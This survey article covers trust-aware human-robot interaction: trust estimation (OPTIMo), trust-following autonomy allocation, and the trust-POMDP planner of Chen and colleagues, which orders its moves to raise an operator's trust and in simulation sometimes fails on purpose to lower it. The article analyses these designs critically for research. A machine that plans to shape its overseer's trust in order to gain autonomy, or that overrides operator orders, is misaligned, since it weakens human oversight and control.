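# Operator Trust as a Signal to Follow or a State to Manage

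## Trust, reliance and control between an operator and a machine

Trust-aware human-robot interaction is a branch of robotics and human-factors engineering concerned with machines that estimate how much a person trusts them and use the estimate when they act. The person, called the operator, supervises the machine or works beside it and can take over or stop it. Examples are a driver in a self-steering car, a pilot using an autopilot, and a person clearing a table next to a robot arm. Operators can rarely check everything the machine does, so they depend partly on trust, and they can trust it too much or too little.

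Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, still a starting point for much of the field, describes one case of too much trust and one of too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and went without their benefits. Engineers want to prevent both problems. One approach is to use a trust estimate, a continuously updated measure of the operator's trust, to decide whether the operator or the machine has control. Another is to use the estimate to choose machine actions that raise or lower the operator's trust.

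### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that a machine or another person will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the vulnerable position itself. Lee and See objected that such definitions do not separate trust from other influences on behaviour, such as workload and operators' confidence in their own skill. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette surveyed the field in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) and found little agreement on a definition, but they ranked Lee and See's among the most thorough, and many robotics researchers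 use it.

Reliance, the behaviour at the end of that sequence, means that the operator lets the machine act instead of intervening. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a reference guide, distinguishes reliance, which is passive, from compliance, in which the operator actively accepts a recommendation or an alert.

Capability is how often the machine succeeds at the task. Guo and Yang (2020) call it reliability in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* and write it as a probability between 0 and 1. Calibrated trust matches capability. Overtrust exceeds it, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it.

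How much an operator should trust a machine depends on the task. A robot arm may handle bottles well and wine glasses badly, so an operator who trusts it equally with both will be wrong about at least one. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when the operator distinguishes between such functions. They say trust should also follow changes in capability over time, since bad weather or poor maintenance can make a machine less capable while the operator's trust stays the same.

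Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so an operator can have one without the other. Lee and See explain that an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet still do the job by hand because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a machine they trust little. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), participants cleared a table together with a robot arm, and those with little trust in the arm still let it pick up plastic water bottles, since a dropped bottle did no harm.

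How loosely trust and reliance are linked matters for any machine that has to infer an operator's trust from their behavior. Some studies find that the two rise and fall together. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 drivers sat in a simulated car that drove itself on a motorway. When the car swerved slightly in heavy rain and half of their pay seemed to be at stake, the drivers reported less trust, took over more often and monitored the drive more closely. *When To Seek Help* (2024) studies machines that can ask a human supervisor for assistance. A linear fit to its survey answers gives 0.63 points more reported reliance for each extra point of trust, though the same people rated both.

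Other evidence suggests a weaker link between trust and reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the published correlations and found them quite low on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 military aviators several flight-like tasks at once, with automation they could switch on. The aviators' self-reported trust did not predict how much they used the automation, but the type of task and their workload predicted parts of that use. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect of trust.

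Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had 80 people judge whether an image held more blue or more orange squares before an automated aid offered its own answer. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over the session for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. Trust ratings stayed flat throughout, but participants tended to switch to the aid's answer more often over time if it was improving and less often if it was worsening. These changes were small, and only the difference between them was statistically significant. On this evidence, trust is one of several influences on reliance, and an operator's interventions are a weak sign of trust unless we also know what was at stake and how busy the operator was.

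### Clearing a table with a robot

Chen and colleagues put three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass on a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time. The operator sees which object the arm is heading for, then either lets it continue or intervenes by picking up the object by hand. The operator knows beforehand how many points the team earns for each outcome.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Operator intervenes | Leaving it to the robot pays if it succeeds |
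|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | ever |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | more than 67% of the time |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | more than 75% of the time |

It is always better for the robot to succeed than for the operator to intervene, because success spares the operator the effort. Dropping a bottle does no harm, but a dropped can spills and a dropped glass breaks.

The last column follows from the others. If the robot succeeds with the glass with probability *p*, leaving the glass to it earns 3 points with probability *p* and loses 9 with probability 1 − *p*, for an average of 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 9. Intervening earns 0, so leaving the glass to the robot is better only if the robot succeeds more than 75% of the time. The same calculation for the can gives 6*p* − 4 and a threshold of two thirds. For a bottle the average is *p*, so leaving it to the robot is better if the robot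 has any chance of success.

These thresholds let us judge reliance without first converting a questionnaire score into a probability. An operator who correctly believes that the arm succeeds 70% of the time with every object should let it handle the bottles and the can but stop it at the glass. Stopping it there is not a sign of undertrust, because the operator's trust matches the arm's capability. Chen and colleagues did observe undertrust. Their arm could handle everything on the table, but some inexperienced participants stopped it at the glass for fear that the glass would fall and break. By the scoring above, each of these interventions loses the team 3 points.

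### Planning around a state the robot cannot observe

The 75% rule treats each grab on its own. But seeing how the arm handles the bottles may affect whether the operator later lets it near the glass. A planner that accounts for this has to look several moves ahead, and it cannot observe one of the facts it needs. Chen and colleagues use the standard framework for such problems, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

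In a POMDP, the state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In the table task, it consists of the objects still on the table and the operator's trust in the robot, since a trusting operator stays put more often. A camera can detect the objects, but trust is a latent state, which the software has to infer because no sensor measures it directly.

A Markov model assumes that once the present state is known, the earlier history adds nothing. Chen and colleagues apply this assumption to trust, using a single number from 1 to 7 to represent everything the operator has seen the robot do. This is a strong simplification, as they acknowledge, because one number cannot show trust rising for bottles while it falls for glasses.

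A belief assigns a probability to each value the latent state might have, and each operator action updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. As an invented example, suppose trust is either low or high, and the robot's software starts by giving each a probability of 50%. Suppose also that a high-trust operator leaves the glass to the robot 90% of the time and a low-trust operator 30% of the time. If the operator intervenes on the glass, the probability of high trust drops from 50% to 12.5%, because high-trust operators intervene 10% of the time and low-trust operators 70%. Letting the robot take a bottle would barely change the probability, since nearly all operators do that whatever their level of trust.

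The reward is the points in the table. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the robot may meet, here every combination of remaining objects and belief about trust. Planning over several steps means looking for the policy with the highest expected total reward over the whole task, even if that means not choosing the next move with the highest immediate reward.

A robot that never fails shows what the longer view changes. If the operator never intervenes, the robot earns 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 points for clearing the table in any order. (Chen and colleagues discount later points by 1% a step, which makes little difference over five objects.) The order matters only because operators do intervene, and may do so less after watching a few successes. With the invented figures, reaching for the glass earns 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points on average with a low-trust operator and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 with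 a high-trust one. Raising the operator's trust from low to high before reaching for the glass therefore adds 1.8 points on average.

If the same robot drops the glass half the time, each attempt averages −3 points. Reaching for the glass then loses an average of 0.9 points with a low-trust operator and 2.7 with a high-trust one, so the planner gains 1.8 points by lowering the operator's trust. Below a 75% success rate the planner gains by lowering trust, and above it by raising trust. The scoring doesn't reward trust itself, so trust matters to the planner only because it affects what the operator will let the robot do.

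### Following trust or planning to change it

In trust-following control, a rule gives the machine more or less control as the trust estimate rises or falls. In a trust-aware planner, the machine chooses its actions partly for their effect on the operator's trust.

Both designs infer trust as a latent quantity, so the inference does not distinguish them. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues describe a model called OPTIMo, which turns a robot's performance and the operator's interventions into a running estimate of trust. They also describe the planner of Chen and colleagues, which uses its estimate to make decisions that can raise or lower the trust. Using a POMDP does not distinguish the designs either, because an engineer could write one in which the operator's trust is hidden but never changes. The software would infer the trust and plan around it but could not change it.

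The designs differ in whether the machine plans to change the operator's trust. A trust-aware planner's model includes trust dynamics, a rule for how trust changes after a success, a failure or an intervention. The planner can then weigh a change in trust like any other consequence of a move, so the 1.8 points in the example become a reason to act.

Trust-following control also changes trust. Lee and See describe a loop in which operators mostly learn what a machine can do by relying on it, so those who distrust it tend not to use it, see little of its work and gain little reason to trust it more. A rule that takes control away from the machine whenever estimated trust falls would probably strengthen this loop. But the rule does not forecast this effect or choose actions for the trust they will produce.

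## Control that follows the operator's trust

Throughout a task, a trust-following controller records evidence of the operator's trust, such as interventions, and updates its trust estimate. An allocation rule then converts the estimate into a level of autonomy, which is how much the machine does without the operator's help or consent. The machine works at that level until the next update. Most of the mathematics is in the estimate, and the allocation rule often fits on one line.

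### Collecting evidence

The most direct way to measure trust is to ask operators how much they trust the machine, but people can't keep answering questions while they search a burning building. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) consider robots that work with emergency crews, so they leave pop-up questions out of their design. They would survey the crew before the mission and then track how often people override a robot, how quickly they decide, and which tasks they delegate. Brain activity, heart rate, sweat and gaze may also vary with trust, but a crew that forms in an emergency is unlikely to be wearing the sensors.

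Webb and Hunt also describe a subtler signal from their own group's work. Twenty-two participants each worked with two robots in an area of about 200 square metres while a tracking system recorded everyone's movements. Changes in participants' trust correlated with how closely they moved in step with the robot they used most. This is one correlation in a small sample, and Webb and Hunt accept that such signals need more research.

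### OPTIMo, a trust estimator

*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) sets out the mathematics of the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo). Xu built it for people who supervise a robot, such as a drone following a coastline or a forest path by camera, and who can take over the steering at any moment.

OPTIMo divides a session into short windows and represents trust in window *k* as a number *t*ₖ between 0 (complete distrust) and 1 (absolute trust). It first predicts how trust will change given the robot's performance:

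expected *t*ₖ = *t*ₖ₋₁ + *a*₀ + *a*₁*p*ₖ + *a*₂(*p*ₖ − *p*ₖ₋₁)

Here *p*ₖ is the share of frames in the window for which the robot's software failed to produce a command. A higher *p*ₖ means worse performance, so we should expect *a*₁ to be negative. The constant *a*₀ lets trust drift up or down regardless of performance, and *a*₂ captures the effect of a sudden change. Xu included the *a*₂ term because several participants said their trust changed when the robot did something unpredictable. Actual trust follows a bell curve around its expected value, cut off at 0 and 1.

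As an invented example, let *a*₀ be 0.02, *a*₁ be −0.3 and *a*₂ be −0.1. An operator with trust of 0.6 has just seen a window without failures, and in the next window the software fails in 40% of frames. Expected trust is 0.6 + 0.02 − 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.46.

OPTIMo then checks this prediction against what the operator did. The probability of an intervention is

*S*(*b*₀ + *b*₁*t*ₖ + *b*₂(*t*ₖ − *t*ₖ₋₁) + *b*₃*x*ₖ), where *S*(*y*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*y*))

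The function *S* turns any number into a probability. The weight *b*₀ represents the operator's general tendency to micromanage, *b*₁ the effect of trust, and *b*₂ the effect of a recent change in trust. The variable *x*ₖ is 1 if the operator had some other reason to take over, such as steering the robot towards a new target, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose *b*₀ is 2, *b*₁ is −6, *b*₂ is 0 and *b*₃ is 3. An operator with no other reason to take over intervenes with a probability of 55% if their trust is 0.3 and 17% if it is 0.6. An intervention is then good evidence of low trust, because it is about three times as likely at the lower value. If the operator was changing the target, the probabilities are 96% and 80%, so an intervention is very weak evidence of low trust.

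Bayes' rule combines the two parts:

new belief in *t*ₖ ∝ sum over *t*ₖ₋₁ of P(operator's action | *t*ₖ, *t*ₖ₋₁) × P(*t*ₖ | *t*ₖ₋₁, performance) × old belief in *t*ₖ₋₁

The sign ∝ means that the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is the same kind of update as in the table-clearing example, except that trust is now continuous and can change between observations. Operators also occasionally press a button to report that they have gained or lost trust, or rate their trust directly, and the model uses these reports as further evidence. The model includes an error rate for the buttons because participants admitted to pressing the wrong one in haste.

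Xu fits ten of the model's parameters separately for each operator. Data from an earlier experiment support this choice: trust ratings depended strongly on who the operator was and how often that person intervened, but only weakly on the robot's record of failures (*p* = 0.08). When participants in that experiment saw the same scenes again, their trust ratings changed even though they intervened about as often as before. Xu takes this as a reason to model trust over time. It also means that intervention frequency alone may not reveal a change in trust.

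Xu reports that OPTIMo predicted operators' own trust ratings more accurately than several earlier models. But the model can discount an intervention only for reasons the designer has listed. If the designer didn't list the risk of breakage, the software would count a justified intervention at the wine glass as distrust. Even when the trust estimate is very accurate, the operator's trust may be mistaken.

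### Thresholds and sliding weights

The simplest allocation rule is a threshold. If the trust estimate is above, say, 0.7, the machine acts, and otherwise the operator does. This rule always makes clear who has control, but control will switch back and forth when the estimate hovers around 0.7 unless the designer adds a margin.

A sliding weight lets both act at once. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking*, used a standard version for a robot arm that people steered from another room:

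*u* = *γu*ᵣ + (1 − *γ*)*u*ₕ

The arm moves towards position *u*, a weighted average of the position chosen by the robot's controller, *u*ᵣ, and the position chosen by the operator, *u*ₕ. The weight *γ* is the level of autonomy, from 0 for full human control to 1 for full robot control. If *γ* is 0.8 and the operator steers 10 cm away from the robot's chosen position, the target moves by only 2 cm. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020) review similar formulas for cars in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* and note that the weight may be fixed or adapt continuously. Setting *γ* equal to the trust estimate would make this a trust-following rule.

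Some evidence suggests that gradual changes in control suit operators better than abrupt ones. *Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024) presents a scheme that adjusts a mobile robot's autonomy using the human's trust in the robot and the robot's trust in the human. Compared with binary switching of control, the scheme reduced operators' workload by 14.3% and improved usability by 9.9%. The gain may come from the smoother handover rather than from the use of trust.

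Trust alone may also be the wrong quantity to follow, because operators' choices between manual and automatic control depend partly on their confidence in their own skill. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* reports experiments in which people could use three automatic controllers. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much they used the controllers. That fit is much closer than the low correlations Patton and Wickens found between trust and reliance, but it doesn't show that trust alone predicts reliance well, because the model also included self-confidence and bias.

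A rule could give the machine control when the operator's trust in it exceeds the operator's self-confidence. With trust of 0.7, a novice whose self-confidence is 0.4 would hand over the task and an expert whose self-confidence is 0.9 would keep it. *Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems* (Saeidi and Wang, 2015) proposes a scheme that allocates control by trust and self-confidence, derived from what it calls objective and unbiased measures. It also analyses the scheme's long-term effects on the robot's performance and the human's workload. If "trust" in such a scheme is a score for recent performance, the rule follows the robot's record more than the operator's opinion of it and may behave quite differently from a rule that uses ratings or interventions.

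Some automation changes its level with the situation rather than with the operator's trust. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, studied automation of this kind that can make decisions itself when time is short. They considered it necessary for safety but doubted that people would accept it, so they asked participants to rate their trust in it. The ratings did not determine who had control.

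### Two schemes for search and rescue

In *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, Li and Zhang (2023) wanted to estimate an operator's trust in robots that are out of sight. In their simulated earthquake, one person and two robots look for victims, put out fires and try to stop a gas leak before it causes an explosion. Only the robots can sense the gas. The person can send a robot an order or ask what it is doing, and the software estimates trust only from these messages and the robots' replies.

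Their estimator gives every possible message a rate, which is high for messages that the team sends often:

rate = *λ*₀ × exp(*θ*₁*S*₁ + *θ*₂*S*₂ + …)

Each *S* describes something that makes a message more or less likely, such as how often the same message has occurred before, how often the other party has written, whether the sender is human, and how much the human trusts the robot. During a practice phase, the software fits the weights *θ* to each participant's messages and trust ratings. It then keeps the weights fixed and uses Bayes' rule to find the levels of trust that best explain the latest messages. For example, if a participant sends fewer status requests to robots they trust, a burst of requests lowers the trust estimate.

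Li and Zhang define a robot's autonomy as the probability that it continues with its own task when given a conflicting order. In stable periods they make autonomy proportional to estimated trust, which is a trust-following rule. At the start of a mission, and after an event that damages trust, the robots also try to build or repair trust, for instance by explaining a decision or apologising. Li and Zhang object to merely adapting to trust because a distrustful operator may micromanage the robots or stop using them.

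They tested the scheme with 16 students. The baseline robots kept one autonomy level throughout, set according to the trust each student reported after practice. With the new scheme, teams avoided the explosion in nearly every trial, significantly more often than with the baseline, and sent fewer commands. Successful teams took about as long with either version. All 16 students preferred the new scheme, though two said people should still have a manual override.

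The baseline also followed trust in a sense, but it used a single old reading. Li and Zhang's scheme both updated the reading and added trust repair, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. Li and Zhang credit the repair, since students tended to start with little trust in the robots. A third condition with updates but no repair would have tested that. The baseline also illustrates how following low trust can be dangerous. A robot with an autonomy level of 0.1 obeys 90% of conflicting orders, including orders to leave a gas leak that the operator cannot detect.

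Webb and Hunt would base the level of autonomy on the stakes as well as on trust. Before a mission, the crew would agree on a document called a Concept of Operations, which sets out who is responsible for what, and when the robots' autonomy should change. If trust is low and the moral consequences are serious, as when an unreliable drone flies near civilians, the document would require less autonomy, so either a person takes over or the drone's software hands back control. If trust is high and the consequences are minor, as when a slow rover maps an empty building, the document might allow full autonomy.

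High trust would not always be enough to justify more autonomy. If a robot had to choose between its task of watching a building and helping a civilian leave, Webb and Hunt would pass the decision to a person, because they think interpreting values in such situations is a human responsibility. Low trust does not always call for less autonomy either, as the plastic bottles showed.

Webb and Hunt propose this rule but haven't tested it. Their drone is also a fairly easy case, because the crew distrusts a machine that is in fact unreliable. An unreliable drone that the crew trusts is more dangerous. Near civilians, the stakes would still be a reason to reduce its autonomy, but over an empty site the rule might leave its autonomy unchanged until it crashed. Webb and Hunt would also have robots or teammates act to lower excessive trust, which goes beyond following the operator's trust.

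### What deference costs

Deference means letting the operator's trust determine who is in control, whether or not that trust is calibrated. In the table-clearing task, this can lose points on the wine glass. By the earlier formula, 12*p* − 9, leaving the robot alone is worth 1.8 points if it succeeds 90% of the time and −7.8 if it succeeds 10% of the time. Intervening is worth 0.

| Robot's success rate | Operator's trust | Who moves the glass | Average points | Loss compared with the better choice |
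|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | high | robot | 1.8 | 0 |
| 90% | low (undertrust) | operator | 0 | 1.8 |
| 10% | high (overtrust) | robot | −7.8 | 7.8 |
| 10% | low | operator | 0 | 0 |

Deferring to the operator's trust causes no loss when that trust is calibrated. Overtrust causes more than four times the loss of undertrust because a broken glass is so expensive. A designer can therefore require more trust before the robot may touch the glass. This is worthwhile as long as it leaves a good robot idle in no more than four extra cases for each case of overtrust it prevents.

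Deference is worthwhile only if operators are right often enough. Suppose half of the robots succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10%, and operators misjudge a fraction *m* of each kind. Deferring to them then earns 0.5 × (1 − *m*) × 1.8 − 0.5 × *m* × 7.8 = 0.9 − 4.8*m* points per glass. Having the operator move every glass earns 0, so deference is better only if operators misjudge fewer than about 19% of the robots. Deference easily beats letting the robots move every glass, which would lose 3 points per glass on average.

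Some of this loss comes from the operator's misjudgement, not from the rule. In the table-clearing task the operator could stop the arm anyway, and a controller with a perfect trust estimate would only anticipate that choice. Errors in the estimate cause further losses. For example, the operator is right to stop an arm with a 70% success rate at the glass. If the software treats the intervention as a sign of low trust in general and gives the operator everything that is left, the team loses 0.7 points on each bottle and 0.2 on the can, or 2.3 points if three bottles and the can remain. A separate trust estimate for each kind of object would avoid the mistake but would need more evidence. A trust-following rule may also give the task to someone who has no time for it, since operators who distrust a machine can be just as busy as those who trust it.

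A rule for switching control could follow performance instead of trust. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, studied a simulated rescue robot that a person could steer with a joypad or send to a point on a map. The software compared the robot's motion with what an expert planner would expect and could switch modes when the difference suggested a problem. The operator could also switch at any time. Such a rule doesn't depend on the operator's opinion of the robot, which may be mistaken. But it needs a reliable standard for good performance, which is easier to find for driving to a point on a map than for deciding which victim to help.

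### The case for deference

An operator may know things that the machine doesn't, and someone has to answer for the result. If the operator's trust determines how much the machine does, the operator can take back control by withdrawing that trust, without first proving that the machine is unreliable. This matters most when the dispute is about what the team should do, because success rates can't settle that question.

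Whether the operator keeps final authority depends on the allocation rule. In Li and Zhang's scheme, a robot with an autonomy level of 0.9 continues its own task in nine out of ten conflicts, so it may ignore an important order from an operator who generally trusts it. With a sliding weight of 0.8 on the robot's input, the operator supplies only a fifth of the command, however hard they pull. A trust-following controller protects the operator's authority only if an override takes effect immediately, whatever the trust estimate.

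A threshold rule is also simple enough that anyone can read it, see which trust level leads to which level of autonomy, and object before the machine goes into use. The estimator is harder to inspect. OPTIMo has ten fitted parameters for each operator, and few operators could tell from them why their estimated trust has fallen. A design that shows the current estimate and lets the operator correct it would be easier to defend than one that adjusts autonomy silently.

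Perhaps the strongest point in favor of a pure follower is that it isn't designed to change anyone's mind, although tuning its rule for team performance might lead it to do so. For some people, that will justify the 1.8 points the team loses when a good robot stands idle. A loss of 7.8 points is much harder to accept, especially if the broken glass represents an injured person.

### More autonomy can raise trust

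Even a controller that only follows trust can change it, through the loop that Lee and See describe. Pan and colleagues tested how autonomy affects trust in the arm that people steered from another room. Each of 24 participants guided the arm along a curved path for ten seconds at a time while tapping a rhythm from memory. The robot's weight *γ* was 0 or 0.2 in low-autonomy rounds and 0.6 or 0.8 in high-autonomy rounds. After each round, participants rated how reliable and capable the robot was. Pan and colleagues compared the rounds at 0.2 with those at 0.8 to allow for adjustment to each new level.

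Participants trusted the robot more when its autonomy was set to 0.8 (*p* < 0.001), although they had less control over it. Autonomy accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in trust scores. Answers to a single question about trust correlated strongly with scores on the longer questionnaire (0.87). Participants also said that the work was less demanding, but their pupil measurements and tapping errors did not clearly change.

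The robot followed the path very accurately, so giving it more weight also improved tracking. Average tracking error was 2.16 cm at low autonomy and 0.83 cm at high autonomy, and participants whose rounds had larger errors tended to report less trust. Much of this improvement comes from the blending formula, which passes on 80% of the operator's deviation from the path when the robot's weight is 0.2 but only 20% when it is 0.8. As Pan and colleagues acknowledge, participants may therefore have responded to good tracking rather than to autonomy itself. An inaccurate robot with the same weight might well have lost their trust. Separating the two explanations would require testing robots of different quality at each level of autonomy.

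The experiment also did not test a trust-following controller. Pan and colleagues set the autonomy levels themselves, so the study shows only that autonomy can affect trust. Under a trust-following rule, trust would also affect autonomy, creating a feedback loop. The participants worked in ten-second trials and were all between 18 and 32 years old, so the loop's behavior over hours or weeks can only be inferred.

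In a small invented model, the robot never fails, the weight *γ* equals the operator's trust, and trust rises each round by a tenth of *γ* because operators learn more from a robot that does more. After three rounds, an operator who starts at 0.7 reaches 0.93, while one who starts at 0.3 reaches only 0.40, so the gap between them grows from 0.4 to 0.53. If *γ* stayed at 0.5 for both, each would gain 0.05 a round and the gap would remain 0.4. In this model, the trust-following rule therefore amplifies differences in operators' initial trust.

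## Planners that treat trust as a state they can change

A trust-aware planner can consider how its actions will affect trust before it takes them. Like OPTIMo, the trust-POMDP that Chen and colleagues built for the table-clearing robot has one formula for how trust changes and another for how trust affects the operator's behaviour. But it also uses these formulas to compare sequences of moves before the robot acts.

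### State, trust dynamics and the operator's choice

Chen and colleagues write the state as *s* = (*x*, *θ*), where *x* records which objects are still on the table and *θ* is the operator's trust. With five objects, each on the table or gone, and seven levels of trust, there are 2⁵ × 7 = 224 states.

Trust changes after each move by the rule

new *θ* ~ Normal(*α*ₑ*θ* + *β*ₑ, *σ*ₑ)

The subscript *e* stands for the event that just happened. The robot can succeed, the robot can fail or the operator can intervene, and each can happen with a bottle, the can or the glass, which makes nine possible events. Each event has its own *α*, *β* and *σ*. The expected new trust lies on the straight line *α*ₑ*θ* + *β*ₑ, and actual trust scatters around it in a bell curve of width *σ*ₑ, so engineers call the rule a linear Gaussian model.

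As an invented example, let *α* be 0.8 and *β* be 1.4 after the robot succeeds with a bottle. An operator who starts with trust of 3 moves, on average, to 3.8 after one bottle, 4.44 after two and 4.95 after three, so each gain is smaller than the one before. If *α* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.6 after a failure, an operator whose trust is 6 drops to 4.8, while one whose trust is 3 drops only to 2.7.

A second pair of formulas leads from trust to behaviour. Trust first determines the operator's belief *b* that the robot will succeed with object *j*:

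*b* = *S*(*γ*ⱼ*θ* + *η*ⱼ)

*S* is the same function that OPTIMo uses to turn any number into a probability. The constants *γ*ⱼ and *η*ⱼ differ between objects, so the same level of trust can go with a high belief about bottles and a low one about the glass. The belief then determines the chance that the operator stays put and lets the robot act:

P(stay put) = *S*(*b* × points for success + (1 − *b*) × points for failure)

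The expression in brackets is the average number of points the operator expects from leaving the object to the robot. Intervening earns 0, so an operator who expects exactly 0 is equally likely to intervene or leave it to the robot. Operators usually pick the option they think is better, and they pick the worse one more often when the expected points are close. The next table applies the formulas to the wine glass, with invented values of 0.8 for *γ* and −2 for *η*.

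| Operator's trust | Belief that the robot will succeed | Average points expected | Chance that the operator stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | −1.8 | 14% |
| 4 | 77% | 0.2 | 56% |
| 5 | 88% | 1.6 | 83% |

The operator's behaviour changes fastest around the 75% break-even point, so two more points of trust can make a likely intervention unlikely.

The second formula probably overstates how often people stop the arm from taking a bottle. A bottle is worth 1 point or 0, so the bracket runs only from 0 to 1 and the chance that the operator stays put only from 50% to 73%. The formula therefore predicts that an operator who trusts the arm completely would still stop it at more than a quarter of the bottles, yet even participants with little trust let the arm take them. Adding a parameter to scale how strongly people respond to points would fix this.

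### Fitting the model to 222 people

Chen and colleagues recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 222 after removing incomplete data and people who failed an attention check. Each participant worked through the table-clearing task on video. After each object, they rated the robot's predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their overall trust from 1 to 7. The researchers used the average of the four ratings as a noisy measurement of *θ*.

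In one data collection session the robot always succeeded, and in another it failed with high probability. The robot can take the five objects in 20 orders, since the three bottles are interchangeable. Chen and colleagues drew half of the orders from a prepared set and the rest at random, to make sure that the data covered the most informative orders, such as glass first and glass last.

They then estimated the parameters by Bayesian inference. Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or fell slightly after interventions. It fell more after a failure when it was already high, and rose more after a success when it was low.

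Evidence that trust helps to predict what operators do is limited. Chen and colleagues compared their model with a trust-free version, in which the operator's belief about each object never changes. The trust-based model had a log-likelihood of −153.37 and the trust-free model −156.40, so the participants' choices were about 21 times as probable under the trust-based model.

But the trust-based model has three more parameters that affect behaviour, one *γ* for each kind of object, and extra parameters improve the fit to the data they are estimated from. The Akaike information criterion, a common correction for this, in effect deducts one unit of log-likelihood per parameter, which leaves the trust-based model with an advantage of 0.03. The criterion is only a rough guide to a Bayesian fit, but it suggests these data hardly favour either model.

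Chen and colleagues attribute the low values of both log-likelihoods to large differences between participants. Their model uses one set of parameters for all participants, whereas OPTIMo fits a separate set for each operator. They also report that the fitted intervention rate for the glass drops sharply only when trust reaches the top of the scale. If that is right, raising an operator's trust from 3 to 4 may achieve less than in the invented example.

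### Why the robot takes the bottles first

To find the best policy, the planner works out how many points each situation is worth. If *B* is the software's belief about the operator's trust, the value of a situation is

value(*x*, *B*) = largest average, over the robot's possible moves, of [points now + 0.99 × value(new *x*, new *B*)]

The average covers every trust level, weighted by *B*, as well as the operator's choice and the robot's success or failure. The software updates its belief by Bayes' rule, as OPTIMo does, using the formulas above for trust and behaviour.

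A move therefore affects the total in three ways: it earns points, it changes which objects remain on the table, and it changes the belief about trust on which later points depend. Since *B* can take infinitely many values, no computer can work through them all. Chen and colleagues use the SARSOP algorithm, which concentrates on the beliefs that the robot is likely to reach if it plays well.

In the invented example, reaching for the glass first earns an average of 0.14 × 3 = 0.4 points with an operator whose trust is 3. If the operator first lets the robot take the three bottles, trust rises to about 5 and the glass earns about 0.82 × 3 = 2.5 points. Starting with the bottles helps because a wary operator has little reason to stop the arm from taking one, and so can see it succeed. An operator who stops the arm at the glass doesn't find out whether it would have succeeded.

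Chen and colleagues compared this planner with a "myopic" one that ignores trust. In the myopic planner's model, no move affects the operator's later decisions, so the order of the objects matters only because later points count 1% less. It therefore takes the objects in descending order of value, first the glass, then the can, then the bottles.

Both planners take the success rate as an input and do not learn it as they go. If the designers set it too high, building trust does harm. Suppose they set it to 100%, but the arm actually drops half the glasses, so that each attempt averages −3 points. Reaching for the glass at once loses 0.4 points on average, because the operator usually intervenes, while reaching for it after the bottles loses 2.5. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the robot's capability stays fixed, and that real capabilities may change over time.

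### Experiments with a robot that never failed

For the first experiment, Chen and colleagues recruited another group online and kept data from 201 people: 101 worked with the trust-POMDP robot and 100 with the myopic robot. The participants again watched videos and answered the trust questions after each step, but the software had no access to their answers and estimated trust from the model. Teams with the trust-POMDP robot earned significantly more points (*F*(1, 199) = 7.81, *p* = 0.006).

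In the second experiment, 20 people from the researchers' university worked in person with a real arm, ten with each planner. The trust-POMDP teams again did significantly better (*F*(1, 18) = 11.22, *p* = 0.004). By these statistics, the groups' average scores differed by about 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 with the real arm. The 1.5 figure comes from a very small sample and may well be too high.

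The extra points came from fewer interventions. In the online experiment, participants with the trust-POMDP robot stopped the arm 54% less often at the can and 31% less often at the glass. With the real arm, nobody in the trust-POMDP group stopped it at the can, and the group stopped it 71% less often at the glass.

The robot never failed in either experiment, so every intervention lost the team points, and any method that discouraged interventions would have raised the score. Complete trust is warranted in a robot that always succeeds, so raising trust and calibrating it were the same thing. The experiments show that the planner can overcome undertrust, but not whether it would hold trust down when the robot is less reliable. Chen and colleagues examined that case in simulations of a robot that usually drops the glass, where the planner sometimes makes the robot fail on purpose.

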